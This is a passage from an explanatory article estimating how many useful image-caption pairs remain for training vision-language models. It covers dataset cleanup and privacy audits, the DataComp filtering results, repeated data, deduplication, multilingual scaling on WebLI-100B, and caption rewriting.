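
To be safe, LAION removed many more pairs that its filters marked as suspicious. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million of the original pairs, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most sexual content. LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. The removals it describes account for at most 176 million of these, and it doesn't explain the rest.

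The cleaning had little effect on the supply of pairs. When Aubin and colleagues kept only the LAION images that were also in the stricter version, they lost 1.29 million from a pool of 121.1 million. The withdrawal had a larger effect, because none of the 5.85 billion pairs had an official copy for eight months.

Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool for personal information and found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also searched the text inside the images for résumés, discarded fakes and illegible documents, and looked online for the people named in the rest. They matched 168 résumés to a real person. Scaled up to the full pool, that is between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés. This is probably an undercount, since a keyword search misses some résumés and many people have no public profile.

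CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses real human faces in at least 100 million images, or about 0.8% of the pool.

This audit doesn't seem to have led to a withdrawal, and Oh and colleagues were still downloading images from a DataComp list in April 2026. Even the people in the personal images would have difficulty removing them. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so someone who deleted their own upload could still have a copy in the dataset under another address.

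## How many are left after filtering and deduplication?

The estimated 29 billion downloadable pairs include many that would teach a model very little, such as a photo of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". To find out which pairs are worth keeping, researchers train the same model on different selections and compare the results.

### DataComp's two filters

Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool for a contest of this kind, called DataComp. In its main track, participants only choose which pairs to keep. The model design, training code and number of samples seen are fixed, so differences in the results come from the data. The contest has four sizes, with pools of 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and each model sees as many samples as its pool contains. A run takes about 4 hours on one graphics processor at the smallest size and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

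The organisers test each model on 38 tasks. The best known is ImageNet, in which the model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, here without any training on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. These are the main results for the largest pool:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's filter | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
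| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

DataComp-1B keeps 11% of the pool, and a model trained on it scores 6.9 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on the whole pool. A model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, reached 73.1%, 6.1 points below the DataComp-1B model. Some of that gap seems to come from training settings. When Gadre and colleagues trained on LAION-2B with their own settings, they got 75.7%, which leaves 3.5 points attributable to the data.

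DataComp-1B contains the pairs that pass two filters, one of which keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The cut-off is a score of 0.243 with the version of CLIP used for the filtering.

The other keeps pictures that resemble ImageNet's. It first drops images whose captions aren't in English or are very short. A clustering program then sorts the remaining images into 100,000 groups of similar pictures, using their CLIP lists. For each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures, the software finds the closest group, and it keeps only the groups matched at least once. The enamel kettle would probably be kept, since ImageNet has a category for teapots.

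In the 1.28-billion-pair pool, this image filter alone keeps 23% of pairs. If the two filters were unrelated, about 7% of pairs would pass both, but 11% do, so a pair that passes one filter is more likely to pass the other.

### From 29 billion pairs to 3 billion

Applying DataComp-1B's retention rate to the larger estimate gives:

$$29\text{ billion} \times \frac{1.38}{12.8} \approx 3.1\text{ billion}$$

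For the roughly 22 billion pairs whose links probably still work, the result is 2.4 billion.

These figures come from one filtering method. Keeping the top 30% by CLIP score would leave 8.7 billion of the 29 billion pairs, with an average score only 1.3 points lower. That rule would keep 30% of any pool, however good or bad its pairs are.

The recipe also suits the ImageNet test especially well, because half of the recipe consists of finding pictures like ImageNet's. But on retrieval tasks, which mostly involve matching pictures with captions, LAION-2B's filter scored higher than DataComp-1B, 62.0% to 60.8%. Language affects the count even more, since the English requirement alone removes about half the pairs in the 128-million-pair pool, including any good ones in other languages.

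### Longer training favours larger sets

The best share to keep also depends on how long the model trains. Gadre and colleagues repeated some of their smaller experiments with ten times as many samples seen. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for different cut-offs by CLIP score.

| Share kept | 12.8 million pairs, normal | Ten times longer | 128 million pairs, normal | Ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
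| All | 2.5% | 10.2% | 17.6% | 37.0% |
| Top 50% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 25.6% | 42.6% |
| Top 30% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Top 10% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 23.1% | not tested |

In the small pool, the top 30% clearly beats the unfiltered data at the normal training length but falls slightly behind it after longer training. Training longer on the top 10% hardly improves results. That subset contains only 1.3 million pairs, so the longer run repeats each one about 100 times.

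Repetition explains much of this, according to Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They start from a standard formula for how a model's error *y* falls as it sees more samples *n*:

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here *d* is the error that no amount of data removes, *a* is a constant that depends on the task, and *b* is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The further *b* is below zero, the faster the error falls. Goyal and colleagues then assume that *b* shrinks towards zero each time the model goes through the same data. On pass *k* it is:

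$$b_k = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}$$

The half-life *τ* is the number of repeats it takes to halve the data's usefulness. If *n*ₖ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass *k*, that pass changes the removable error, *y* − *d*, as follows:

$$y_k - d = (y_{k-1} - d) \times \left(\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}}\right)^{b_k}$$

Each pass multiplies the removable error by a factor closer to 1 than the one before. The team's fitted value of *b* is −0.18 for the best tenth of a 128-million-pair pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. With a half-life of 4 passes, chosen here for illustration, *b* for the best tenth shrinks to about −0.04 by the tenth pass. That pass would cut the removable error by 0.4%, while the same number of fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth would cut it by 1%. In the team's own fit, the best tenth becomes less useful than the fourth-best after four passes.

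Their experiments show the same reversal. After 128 million samples, training on the 10% of the pool kept by a LAION-style filter beat training on the unfiltered data by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair some 35 times, training on the unfiltered data gave better results.

The crossover may come much later in larger pools. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other pairs as well as its own, so doubling the number of pairs gives four times as many possible comparisons, and the model takes longer to exhaust them. This fits Gadre and colleagues' table, where the model saw each pair in the top 30% about 33 times in both of the longer runs, but that selection lost to the unfiltered data only in the small pool.

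But the DataComp-1B recipe has the same weakness. In the 128-million-pair pool, combining the two filters scored 30.5% at the normal training length, compared with 28.5% for the CLIP-score filter alone. After longer training, the combination scored 41.5% and the CLIP-score filter alone scored 43.6%. The estimate of 3 billion therefore applies to runs of about 13 billion samples, which use each pair in DataComp-1B about nine times. A developer who trains for much longer would probably want to keep more pairs.

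### How many are copies?

The filters judge each pair separately, so every copy of a good picture can pass. To find copies, researchers usually compare the images' CLIP lists and treat two images as duplicates if the lists are close enough. The count depends heavily on what counts as close enough, as Gadre and colleagues found when they tried three thresholds on the 128-million-pair pool:

| Threshold | Pairs left | Share removed | ImageNet |
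|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 128 million | 0% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.8 million | 22% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 85.9 million | 33% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 29.6 million | 77% | 22.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the method is surely removing images that are similar but not duplicates. Deduplication alone also probably doesn't explain the rise in accuracy, because the team kept the copy with the highest CLIP score from each group, which improved the captions too. When they first kept only the top 30% by CLIP score, removing duplicates at the two stricter thresholds raised accuracy by less than half a point, and the loosest threshold lowered it from 28.5% to 25.2%.

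The 128-million-pair pool is a random 1% of CommonPool, and a sample like this hides most copies. If an image appears twice in the full pool and one copy lands in the sample, the other has only a 1% chance of landing there too. For an image with *m* copies, the expected share of its sampled rows that are redundant is:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.99^{m}}{0.01\,m}$$

| Copies in the full pool | Redundant rows in the full pool | Redundant rows in a 1% sample |
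|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 97% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

At any threshold, the full pool should therefore contain a larger share of duplicates than the test found. How much larger depends on whether most copies come in twos and threes or in huge groups. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) avoids the problem by searching 8 million consecutive rows of LAION-2B. The dataset lists similar websites together, so large groups of copies are more likely to show up.

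Searching the whole collection is better still. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compressed the CLIP lists so that an ordinary machine with 32 gigabytes of memory could compare them in several days. Their largest count was 682 million duplicates, or 29% of LAION-2B's 2.32 billion pairs. By their check, about 91% of the flagged images were real duplicates, which would make about 620 million, but they expect the method missed some. They didn't train a model on the remaining pairs, so their work doesn't show whether removing the duplicates affects accuracy.

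Researchers at Meta (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) tested deduplication in *SemDeDup* on 440 million pairs from LAION-2B that had already passed extra quality filters. They sorted the images into 50,000 groups and compared images only within each group, which greatly reduced the number of comparisons. At the strictest threshold, the method removed 20% of the pairs. Many duplicates were product photos that several online shops had cropped or framed differently. One group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

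The team could remove 37% of the pairs without losing accuracy. Removing half the pairs and training half as much lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 68.74% to 68.27%. Training longer on the same half, but still for a quarter less time than on the full set, raised accuracy to 69.21%.

Abbas and colleagues adjusted the threshold until they reached the size they wanted, so the 50% doesn't measure how many copies there were. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) uses the method in the same way, keeping 63% of the LAION subset and 80% of DataComp's 128-million-pair pool.

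The stricter counts are a better guide to the number of copies. If 20% to 30% of the 3.1 billion selected pairs are duplicates, between 2.2 and 2.5 billion different images remain. The number could be lower, because the 20% comes from a subset of LAION-2B, which probably misses some copies, as the 1% sample does.

### What 100 billion pairs add

ImageNet may be a poor guide to the value of the discarded pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested this at Google DeepMind with WebLI-100B. They removed harmful images and personal information but didn't filter for quality or language. They then trained models on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs and on the full set, using 100 billion samples each time. Training therefore went through the smallest set 100 times and the full set once.

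The table gives the accuracy of their largest model, converted from the error rates they report.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, matching a caption to a picture | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Landmarks around the world | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a picture comes from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

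Going from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs improved results on all four tests. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion made almost no difference on ImageNet or COCO, and the team found no significant change across all its standard Western-centred tests. On those tests, ten passes over 10 billion pairs worked about as well as one pass over 100 billion.

The gain was much larger on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world, and on searches in less common languages, which improved more than searches in widely used ones. These languages are so rare in web data that even a huge collection contains few examples. Telugu makes up 0.036% of WebLI-100B, or about 36 million pairs. A 10-billion-pair sample would have only 3.6 million pairs in Telugu, compared with 3.5 billion in English.

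Wang and colleagues also used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. The CLIP selection did better on Western-centred tasks but worse on tasks that test cultural diversity. A different filter, which they trained on their own multilingual data, had a similar drawback. Both sets in the CLIP comparison were in English, so it doesn't measure how CLIP filtering affects other languages. But selecting only English text would alone exclude nearly two thirds of WebLI-100B.

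The team partly made up for the shortage of data in rare languages by showing the model that data more often. They raised the share of seven rare languages, together about 0.8% of the data, to 1% each. This improved scores in those languages but slightly lowered scores in the others. Raising Maori from about 0.001% of the data to 1% means showing the model each Maori pair roughly 1,000 times as often. Beyond some point, finding new pairs would presumably help more than repeating the old ones.

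### Rewriting poor captions

A good image can fail a CLIP-score filter because its caption is useless. A captioning model can write a new caption, which could recover some of the roughly 20 billion pairs that would be lost by keeping only the top 30% of the 29 billion.

In 2023 Gadre and colleagues tested LAION-COCO, a set of 600 million LAION-5B images with machine-written captions. A model trained on it for 1.28 billion samples scored 35.5% on ImageNet, while one trained on LAION-2B with its original captions scored 58.5%. The gap on retrieval was much smaller, with 49.4% for LAION-COCO and 52.5% for LAION-2B. The two sets contain different selections of images, so the captions may not account for the whole difference.

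Adding LAION-COCO, which has machine-written captions, to COYO-700M, which has ordinary alt text, raised the retrieval score from 54.9% to 58.9% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 54.7% to 52.8%. A likely reason is that machine-written captions describe the scene well but leave out specific names. The caption might be "a brown dog on a lawn" where the original alt text gave the breed, and many of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds.

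Captioning models have improved a lot since 2023, so rewriting captions would probably recover more pairs today. It still can't recover a name that isn't visible in the picture or make 318,000 "Image not found" icons useful for training.
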